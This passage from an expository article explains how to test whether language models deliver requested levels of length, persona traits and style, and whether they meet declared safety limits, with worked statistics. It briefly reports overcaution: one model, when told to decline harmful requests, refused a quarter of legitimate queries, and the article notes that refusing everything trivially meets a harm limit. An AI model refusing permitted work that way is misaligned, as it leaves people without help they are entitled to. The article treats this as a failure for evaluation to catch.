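4. Plot the average score at each level against the level requested. A perfect model gives a diagonal line.

Five measures describe how closely outputs follow the request. The slope, also used to compare scorers, is ideally 1. Order is how often a higher requested level leads to a higher score. The mean error is the average distance between the requested levels and the average scores. Spread is how much individual outputs vary at one level, and the reachable range runs from the model's lowest average score to its highest.

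No single figure is enough. These three invented models all have a mean error of exactly 1:

| Model | Average scores for requests of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Slope | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 3.0, 5.0, 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

An operator can correct for model A's error by always requesting one point more than they want. Model B delivers a 6 when the request is 7, but delivering an 8 would take a request of 11, which is above the top of the ten-point scale. Model C works like a switch and may have no setting that delivers a 5.

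The number of prompts usually matters more than the number of outputs per prompt for estimating an average score precisely. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 20 points between prompts and about 15 points between outputs for the same prompt. Ten outputs on each of ten prompts give an average with a standard error of 6.5 points. With one output on each of 100 prompts, the total number of outputs is the same, but the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

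### Length

Length is a good first test because a program can count words exactly. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench, a benchmark that combines 360 tasks with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three wordings ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Each length is double the one before, which suits relative errors, since fifty extra words matter far more in a 64-word reply than in a 4,096-word one. *LARFT* (2026) reports two measures on this benchmark, the share of replies within an accepted deviation and the average relative deviation.

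The wording of the request determines what counts as an error. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight models wrote about 28 topics under various word limits. Their replies stayed close to limits of 50 to 200 words. With a limit of 1,000, Grok 4 averaged 280 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881. A plot of Grok 4's reply length against the limit would have a low slope, but a 280-word reply is within a 1,000-word limit. For an "at most" request, the operator should report how often outputs exceed the limit.

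A cut-off on output length can also hide the true error. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) describes a test that asked models for 15 tokens and stopped them at 20. Of 91,720 outputs, 99% exceeded 15 tokens, and the average was 19.8. An average that close to the maximum means at least about three-quarters of the outputs reached the cut-off. Nobody can tell from these data how long the models would have continued, which is a reason to set the cut-off far above the highest requested length.

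Models also seem to lose track of how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small open models made larger errors on longer texts, both in estimating their output length and in meeting a requested length. Llama-3.1-8B counted words more accurately than tokens, and it also met word targets more closely than token targets.

#### L1: a trained length request

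Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to control the length of its reasoning. They added "Think for n tokens" to math problems, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. It would have to miss by more than about 3,300 tokens to score lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, which earns 0.

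The requested lengths were 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The average output length was within about 3% of the request on math problems and 20 to 40% away on other subjects. The larger errors came mainly from requests for long outputs on general-knowledge questions, which seldom need long reasoning. Training the model to control length lowered its accuracy by about 1% compared with a version of the same model trained without length control.

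The 3% comes from the formula (average length − n) / n, which compares the average length with the requested length n, so long and short replies can cancel out. If half the replies to a 1,000-token request had 500 tokens and half had 1,500, the error would be zero, although every reply missed by 50%. A split that extreme is unlikely, because Aggarwal and Welleck also plot the distribution of lengths and describe the outputs as usually close to the request. Averaging the size of each reply's error would still give a fairer single figure.

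According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver used the same rewards for a larger model but trained it on only five token budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384. A test of that model should include budgets between those five, such as 3,000 tokens, because the model was not trained on them.

### Persona Dosing: calibrating a setting

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to deliver a requested amount of a trait that no program can count, such as flattery or humor. It uses a small added network, the controller, rather than labels. The controller changes the language model's internal activity as the model writes. A written description selects the trait, and a strength setting from 0 to 3 determines how large the change is.

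The controller's training examples all express their trait clearly, and none is labeled with an intensity level, so a strength of 1.5 has no defined meaning until someone measures its effect. A label such as "quality:6" has an intended meaning, but whether the model's outputs match it must also be measured, using the same calibration.

Jin and colleagues split 20 questions for each trait into ten for calibration and ten for the test. The model answered every calibration question ten times at each of 13 strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and separately rated the answer's coherence, meaning how intelligible it was.

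The averages should rise with strength, but chance can make one dip. Isotonic regression removes such dips by finding the closest curve that never falls. Suppose strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave averages of 10, 30, 50, 44 and 80. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their mean:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 10 | 30 | 50 | 44 | 80 |
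| Fitted average | 10 | 30 | 47 | 47 | 80 |

The operator then reads the curve backward to find the strength for each request. A request for 40 is 10/17 of the way from 30 to 47, so the strength is 1.59. A request for 47 matches two strengths, so the operator uses the weaker one, 2. Requests for 5 and 90 fall outside the curve's range, so the operator marks them as unreachable before the test begins. This keeps anyone from quietly dropping requests that turned out badly.

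#### Results on new questions

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of seven traits, including sycophancy, humor and rudeness. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the outputs averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The mean error is 3.55 points, and the slope of the averages against the requested scores is 1.11.

Llama-3.1-8B did worse on hallucination, the confident invention of facts. The same four requests gave 38.3, 46.1, 63.6 and 70.8, with a mean error of 9.3 and a slope of 0.58. The steering strength for the lowest request was only 0.12, close to no steering. The model evidently invented fewer facts on the calibration questions than on the test questions, so the lowest requested level seemed reachable on the ten calibration questions but was not reachable on the ten test questions.

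| Model | Reachable requests, of 28 | Reachable and coherent | Within 10 points of the request | Mean error on reachable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 19 | 17 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 20 | 16 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 13 | 11 | 4.7 |

Gemma has the smallest mean error, but that figure excludes the half of the requests it could not handle. The fourth column compares all three models on the same basis, and Gemma ranks last.

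Some of the gaps occur because the strength setting can only add a trait, so it cannot take a model below its ordinary level. Each model could reach only one of the four optimism levels. Gemma could reach none of the hallucination levels, probably because it already scored above 80 on those questions without steering.

Coherence needs to be checked separately on new questions. In a separate test with three traits, Jin and colleagues chose the setting that expressed each trait most strongly while keeping average coherence on the calibration questions at 75 or higher. On the test questions, average coherence stayed at 75 or higher for two of the traits in Qwen but only one in Llama.

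Much of the accuracy seems to come from the calibration rather than the controller. Jin and colleagues applied the same calibration to a much simpler method, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. On 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, scores from three other judge models showed no statistically significant difference in targeting error. But the controller produced more coherent answers, and in a comparison on Qwen it reached 11 of 12 requests, while the simpler method reached nine.

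#### After an update

Further training of the Qwen controller lowered the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues didn't test the old settings on the new controller. But after the update, a strength of 1.18 already gave a score of 80.6, so an operator who kept the old value of 1.49 would probably have got more than 80 instead of 60. A conditioned model also needs to be rechecked after any further training, even if its labels keep the same names.

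#### Averages that hide a split

The calibration targets only the average score over questions and answers. Suppose a request for 40 produces answers that score 10 in 60% of cases and 85 in the other 40%. The average score is 40, but individual answers miss the request by an average of 36 points, and none is moderately sycophantic.

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user tells Llama that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. At requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80, single answers scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. Over all questions, the average score at a request of 40 was close to the target, at 38.1. One set of answers isn't enough to tell how common jumps like the one from 14.6 to 83.4 are, and Jin and colleagues don't report the spread of individual scores.

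Calibration can't fix a split in the scores, because it only moves the setting up or down. A histogram of scores at each level would reveal the split, as would the share of outputs within a stated distance of the request. That share also reflects a customer's experience better than the average does, because each customer reads only one reply.

### Several properties at once

A requested-versus-achieved curve follows one property and misses side effects. The space in which Chang and colleagues plot rewriting requests, which they call goal-space, covers both. Each of its axes runs from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high). Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested point and ẑ the rewritten text. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the last two:

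steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

Dividing the two parts of this error by suitable distances gives the other two measures:

miscalibration = (part along the request) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose the axes are reading difficulty and formality. The text starts at (0.2, 0.5), and the user wants it harder to read but equally formal, at (0.6, 0.5). The model's version scores (0.5, 0.8). It is 0.1 too low in difficulty and 0.3 too high in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. The requested change was 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text actually moved by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

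Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one. A value of 0.71 means the text moved at 45 degrees to the request. Orthogonality has to be reported with miscalibration, because a text that moved in exactly the opposite direction would also have an orthogonality of 0.

#### The probe

Ordinary chat logs contain many requests for longer and more formal text but few for shorter and more formal text. Chang and colleagues wanted every combination to count equally, so they measured four properties of 8,303 passages from news, Reddit, novels and television synopses, then sampled 64 spread evenly over the space of those properties. Each passage got 32 requests, for 2,048 in total, and each request changed three of the four properties. The prompts used words instead of numbers, with "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. The scoring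 sorts changes into the same broad bands, so small differences in how a model interprets "slightly" don't lower its score.

The newest models in the test were GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, all from early 2025, so the results describe that generation. The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Llama-3.3-70B's median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount but caused nearly the same side effects as smaller ones.

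Requests that went against the usual pattern were harder. Llama-3.3-70B's error was 0.404 when it had to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to raise one and lower the other.

#### Prompting, selection and training

Chang and colleagues tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. Detailed instructions that didn't tell the model to leave everything else unchanged lowered its median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. No prompt they tried removed the side effects.

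Best-of-N sampling, which generates N versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four versions, the 8-billion-parameter model's error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error on a single attempt. The model can therefore produce outputs close to the request but rarely does. Each further doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031.

They then used reinforcement learning on two axes, difficulty and formality, with a request to change only one. These are averages over 1,024 rewrites:

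| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error more than halved that error but didn't reduce the side effects. Before training, the model's orthogonality was misleadingly low because the model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects but doesn't do what the user asked. The last two rows show that when an operator optimises one measure alone, the other gets worse.

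Chang and colleagues also asked the trained model to change both properties. The gap in orthogonality between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to control the two properties separately. But the gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the easier same-direction requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, orthogonality fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

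Reading-difficulty formulas can reveal a side effect that readers might not notice. In one example, the trained model made a news story more casual by adding filler phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the text's reading level, calculated from word and syllable counts, rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

### Numbers in the prompt

The cheapest control is a number in the prompt, with no special training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with instructions such as "formality: 2/7". They compared it with a method that changes the model's next-token probabilities directly:

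log p_λ(token) = log p(token without the instruction) + λ · [log p(token with it) − log p(token without it)]

If "sincerely" normally has a 2% probability and 6% after "be formal", the instruction triples it. With λ at 1, the instruction has its ordinary effect. With λ at 2, the method multiplies the original 2% by nine, and with λ at −1 it divides it by three. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

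Zhang and colleagues requested levels from 1 to 7 for 35 attributes of style, and a judge model rated the outputs on the same scale. The average slope was 0.32 with numbers in the prompt and 0.61 with the decoding method. Numbers worked less well when the prompt contained several of them, according to a second judge, GPT-5.4:

| Attributes set at once | Slope, numbers in the prompt | Slope, decoding method |
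|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The averages hide large differences. For anger, the decoding method raised the slope from 0.17 to 0.81. For generosity, it lowered the slope from 0.31 to −0.08, so a higher setting made the text slightly less generous.

A straight line also describes the decoding method's curve poorly. The seven levels corresponded to λ values from −10 to 10, and the effect stopped growing at about 3.3 (level 5), so requests for levels 5, 6 and 7 must have produced similar text. The slider in the finished system covers only the range from 0 to 3, and the slope of 0.61 doesn't apply there.

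Three of the researchers rated 126 outputs themselves to check the first judge. Agreement was moderate, at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. A judge that rarely gives extreme ratings would flatten both curves, so the finding that one method's curve is steeper is more reliable than the measured slope of either.

#### Asking another model to write the instruction

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write system prompts that would give a chatbot a trait, such as empathy, at a level from 1 to 10. Three people then rated 60 of these prompts without being told the intended level, and their ratings differed from that level by 0.99 points on average.

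 Someone who always answered 5.5 would be off by 2.5, so the written instructions conveyed the intended levels well.

These people rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies. Karny and colleagues also measured the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B just before it replied. This activity rose with the intended level for all six traits, with an R² of at least 0.90. R² is the square of the correlation and, like the LunarLander correlation, doesn't show whether the amounts are right. Neither result gives the tracking error of the replies, but they do suggest testing whether the slope of the outputs rises above 0.32 when a capable model first turns "formality: 2/7" into a description of what a 2 looks like.

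### Side effects of internal controls

Methods that act inside the model offer a wider range of settings than prompts, but they tend to disturb the model's other behavior more. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models using a suite called SteerScope. For each method, they scored how strongly a requested concept appeared in the outputs, from 0 to 2. They also measured losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other areas, and averaged eleven of these losses into one figure.

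No method that steers internal activity expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. For most adjustable methods, the side effects grew as the strength increased. These results are from the smaller model, each method at the strength that gave its best overall score:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
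|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned internal control | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS, a learned internal control | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Jin and colleagues adapted the FLAS design for Persona Dosing. Their coherence rating measures whether an answer is intelligible, so it could fail to flag an answer that reads well but strays from the question. An operator calibrating such a control should record relevance and accuracy at every level of the grid.

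SteerScope tests how strength affects outputs, but it doesn't test whether outputs reach a requested level. Its prompt baseline has only one strength, so it can't be set to produce a moderate amount of a concept. A prompt is the better option for someone who only wants the concept present, while someone who needs graded levels may have to accept more side effects. The effect of MANCELLE's strength setting rises unevenly, so that setting needs the same calibration and checks.

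The test prompts also need to resemble those in use. When Yang and colleagues switched the questions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the gain in concept score from prompting rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.03, but the gain from FLAS at the same strength fell from 1.06 to 0.47. An operator who had calibrated FLAS on English questions would have got less than half the intended effect in the other languages.

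## Testing a declared safety limit

A safety limit is one-sided, while a target can be missed in either direction. If an operator requests a sycophancy score of 40, answers that score 30 and 50 miss by the same amount. But if a company declares that at most 1% of its chatbot's replies may contain harmful advice, a rate of 0.2% meets the limit and a rate of 1.8% breaks it, although both differ from 1% by 0.8 percentage points. A control whose results fall evenly on both sides of its target has errors that average close to zero, but if aimed at the limit, it would break it about half the time. The operator therefore has to aim below the limit, with a wider margin when the measurements are less certain.

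Rare failures also matter more for a safety limit than for a target such as formality. A test with a few hundred outputs can show whether requests for more formality produce more formal text, but it will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies. A system that produces a million replies a day would fail this way about 1,000 times daily.

A model that refuses everything meets any limit on harm, so the operator needs a second limit on how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

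### Averages, prompts and single outputs

Suppose a model always gives harmful advice on 5 of 1,000 prompts and never on the others. If users send all the prompts equally often, the expected rate of harmful advice is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%. If the limit applies to each prompt separately, the model breaks it, because the rate for five of them is 100%. A limit on every output is stricter still, because no reply may exceed a declared amount of harm, even rarely.

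Whether a safety limit applies to every output or to an average matters most when users can try again. If a prompt produces harmful advice 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing it at least once, even if the average rate across all users is tiny. Written rules can leave unclear which kind of limit is meant. A CoSA rule against severed limbs reads like a limit on every output, but the CoSA tests measure how often outputs break the rules on average.

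### Safety as a Budget: limits on two average rates

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, with one limit on harmful help and another on needless refusal. Both are limits on the expected rate. The training uses GRPO, and each limit has a penalty weight λ. After every training step,

new λ = old λ + 0.5 · (estimated rate − limit)

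with λ kept between 0 and 10. If the scorer estimates that 20% of replies give harmful help and the limit is 10%, the weight rises by 0.05. It keeps rising until the estimate comes down to the limit, and it shrinks when the estimate is lower.

Han found two ways this can fail. The update relies on the scorer's average, so a biased scorer shifts the limit. If the scorer overstates the rate by b and training settles at a limit of ε, the true rate is ε − b. One scorer, an open 4-billion-parameter model, estimated the rate of needless refusals at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point bias, a limit of 10% in effect required a true rate of −6%. The penalty on refusals kept growing although the model rarely refused a legitimate request, and this pressure against refusing left the limit on harm with little effect. A scorer that understates the rate can leave a limit with no effect.

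The other failure comes from GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, a reply with harm score p gets a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)p. Replies with harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6 get rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 when λ is 0, and 0.2 and −1.4 when λ is 3. GRPO standardises both pairs to +1 and −1, so the penalty has no effect.

Han corrects the scorer's average with a few hundred labelled training replies and either skips the division or standardises the reward and penalty separately.

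The table shows one training run per limit, without the division. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions and was less biased than the open model. A separate model judged the replies to 1,037 new adversarial prompts, and a stricter judge also received the images. The last column is an estimate for the whole set based on one person's labels for 200 replies.

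| Limit on harmful help | Estimate at end of training | New prompts, text judge | New prompts, image-reading judge | New prompts, human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 12.2% | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 15% | 12.0% | 19.7% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 9% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 8.2% |

Tighter limits lowered harm by every measure. At the end of training, the harm rate was well below the 20% limit but slightly above the 10% limit, and it also exceeded the 5% limit. On the new prompts, the text judge and the human audit found the model within the 10% limit, while the image-reading judge found it well over. The text judge's figures are more reliable because it agreed more closely with the human annotator, though it flagged only 72% of the replies the annotator considered harmful.

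Results were better with the corrected open scorer and separate standardisation. With both limits at 10%, harmful help on the new prompts averaged 4.8% over three runs, and needless refusal averaged 4%. A model trained without limits also stayed under 10% for harmful help, at 8.9%, so the drop from 8.9% to 4.8% is better evidence for the method than meeting the limit is. The limit applied to harder prompts, which Han had selected because the original model answered each one sometimes harmfully and sometimes not.

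HADES is a set of attacks that hide the harmful request in specially optimised images. The same models gave harmful help in response to 12.8% of these attacks, which is less than half the 28.9% rate without limits but still above the 10% limit.

Han also tried instructing the original model to decline harmful requests. Harm fell to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of the legitimate queries held out for testing. An operator who had declared only a limit on harm would have accepted this result.

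### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation: a limit on average cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. They use best-of-N sampling with 20 replies per prompt and rank the replies by

helpfulness − λ · cost

The cost comes from a reward model trained on judgements of harm. The limit applies to the expected cost, averaged over prompts and replies.

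To set λ, the researchers sample 20 replies to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and search for the weight at which the average cost meets the limit. The search is quick because, in theory, the average cost never rises as λ rises. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they found:

| Limit on average cost | Penalty weight λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
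| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None works | – |

The method met every limit except −5.0, which it showed was unreachable. The jump in λ at −4.5 is a useful warning, because at that weight helpfulness hardly affects which reply the program keeps.

The weakness of this limit is its unit, since a cost of −4 means nothing outside this scorer. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because Llama's replies already had a low average cost. An operator who starts from "at most 1% harmful replies" can't convert that into an average cost without human labels, and even then the average may meet the limit despite harmful replies. If 90 replies have a cost of −6 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −4.4, which meets the limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

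The mathematical result is exact when a program samples whole replies from the best solution to the KL-penalised problem, with helpfulness − λ · cost as the reward. Keeping the best of 20 replies only approximates this, so an operator still has to measure the achieved cost. Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated λ a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token. They also prove a bound on the error in λ that shrinks with more prompts and replies, but it is too loose to use. One of its terms exceeds ten trillion when scores lie between −5 and 5, λ can go up to 2 and the KL penalty weight is 1.

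GPT-4o-mini, used as an independent scorer, did not confirm the effect. Its harmlessness ratings were about the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings both reflect overall quality, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scorers. That is plausible, but the limit still has no support from a different kind of scorer.

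### InferenceGuard: a limit for every output

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to keep every reply within a safety limit with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means in mathematics. Their program, InferenceGuard, gives each reply a budget of points and deducts points for unsafe content in each passage as the model writes. If the budget is 10 and the first three passages use 2, 3 and 4 points, one point remains, so a continuation that uses 2 gets a prohibitive penalty. The program explores several continuations at once, and a small network predicts which of them will finish within the budget.

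The theorem says that a policy that minimises the penalised objective stays within the budget with probability one. It rests on these assumptions:

1. Costs are never negative, so a later passage can't earn back what an earlier one spent.
2. The model's internal state and the remaining budget together determine the costs and probabilities of what comes next.
3. The penalised cost is bounded, measurable, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the current one. These are technical conditions that ensure an optimal policy exists for any finite penalty.
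4. The optimal policy has a finite expected cost even when the penalty is infinite. In other words, the model can write a reply within the budget.

The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, but the program only searches for a good one. It tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a predictor that can be wrong. With a budget of 10, every reply from Beaver-7B-v3, a model with safety training, met the limit. Only 91.04% of replies from Alpaca-7B, which had no such training, met it, so about one in eleven exceeded a limit meant to hold for all replies. The guarantee also doesn't yet cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

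A simpler way to enforce a limit on every output is to have a program score each finished reply and replace any that exceeds the limit with a fixed refusal. No reply then breaks the limit according to that scorer, but there are more refusals. Neither approach helps when the scorer gives a harmful reply a low score.

### Behavioural calibration: answering above a confidence threshold

Some limits concern error rather than harm. An operator can declare a risk threshold t and have the model answer only when its chance of being right is at least t. If the model estimated those chances exactly, every answer would have a risk of error of at most 1 − t. Tests can check only whether this limit holds on average, meaning that at most a fraction 1 − t of the answers are wrong.

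Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a threshold t in the prompt and trained the model with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. The model abstained more as training went on, but how often it abstained depended little on t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same weak dependence in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may respond more to the threshold. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B adjusted to the stated threshold but gave its own confidence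 only about two-thirds of the proper weight.

Wu and colleagues got better results by having the model state its confidence p with each answer and applying the threshold afterwards. The reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 1.2p − p², which is highest at p = 0.6, so the best strategy is to state its true chance of being right.

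A 4-billion-parameter model trained on math was tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. Its accuracy on the problems it answered was at or close to the required level at all thresholds. Several frontier models that were only asked to state their confidence fell below that level at strict thresholds.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate selector on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to estimate whether an answer from Qwen3-14B was right. The table combines both experiments. The bounds for Wu and colleagues' model follow from its accuracy and the share of questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain.

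| Model and test questions | Threshold | Error allowed | Error among answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | 0.50 | 50% | At most 36% | At most 61% |
| Wu and colleagues, SimpleQA | 0.50 | 50% | At least 89% | At most 52% |
| Terven and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | About 41% |
| Terven and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
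| Terven and colleagues, NQ-Open | 0.65 | 35% | 45.7% | 14.7% |
| Terven and colleagues, NQ-Open | 0.85 | 15% | 33.8% | 4.3% |

Both systems met their limits on questions like those in training but failed to meet them on new kinds of questions. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, as comparable to that of some frontier models. The comparison is accurate, but an operator who relied on the threshold would have got mostly wrong answers.

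Grading may explain part of the excess on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed one, and a review of 75 NQ-Open replies found 19 that were right despite failing to match. Moon saw a similar failure after calibrating a threshold of 0.75 on TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA questions, where less than 75% of the answers were right.

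### How many outputs a test needs

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Verifying a limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure. The same rule applies to InferenceGuard's perfect score. Zero failures on all 3,400 test prompts in its dataset would show a failure rate below about 0.09%, not zero. No finite test can confirm that every output meets a limit, though a single failure would disprove it.

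Demanding zero failures also rejects many good models. A test that allows a few failures needs more outputs but is fairer. All three tests below wrongly accept a model with a true rate of 0.1% only about 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
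| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |

The operator has to decide how many outputs to test and how many failures to allow before testing begins. If someone tests five versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

The outputs must also be independent. Ten outputs for each of 300 prompts make 3,000, but if each prompt either always or never leads to harm, the extra outputs add no information and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. To bound an expected rate, one output per prompt is the safest design. It can't establish a limit for every prompt, because 3,000 clean outputs on 3,000 prompts could occur even if one prompt in 2,000 failed every time. To show that a particular prompt stays below 0.1%, the operator needs 3,000 clean outputs for that prompt alone.

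### When a judge model counts the failures

Few operators can have people read thousands of outputs, so a judge model usually does it. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag

0.9 · 0.1% + 0.01 · 99.9% ≈ 1.1%

of the outputs. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, and a model that is exactly at its limit seems to exceed it elevenfold.

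If s is the share of harmful outputs the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs it flags, the corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Here the correction gives (1.09% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to the failure rates of language models.

The operator has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With q for the flagged rate, θ for the corrected rate, n judged outputs, and m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs with human labels, it is

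[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

With 3,000 judged outputs, 1,000 labelled harmless outputs and 100 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 0.41 percentage points. The 95% interval is 0.1% plus or minus 0.8 points, which is too wide to test a limit of 0.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from f. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the operator would need about 190,000 labelled harmless ones to narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.05 points. The correction works well for limits of 5 or 10%, but not for limits far below the judge's false alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close.

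For strict limits, it is better to have people check every flagged output, which in the example means reading about 33 of 3,000. This removes the judge's false alarms, so the only error left to account for is the harm it misses. If people confirm no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/(s · n), where s is the share of harmful outputs the judge catches and n is the number of outputs tested. Testing a limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,300 outputs with a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs, and about 4,200 with one that catches 72%, as Han's did.

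Estimating s requires examples of harm that people found without the judge's help. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures. The same judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and the study concludes that a reported rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without independent human labels. An operator who wants a formal pass-or-fail rule can use the test in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model despite uncertainty about the judge. The test needs fewer samples when the judge is better or the model is far below its limit.

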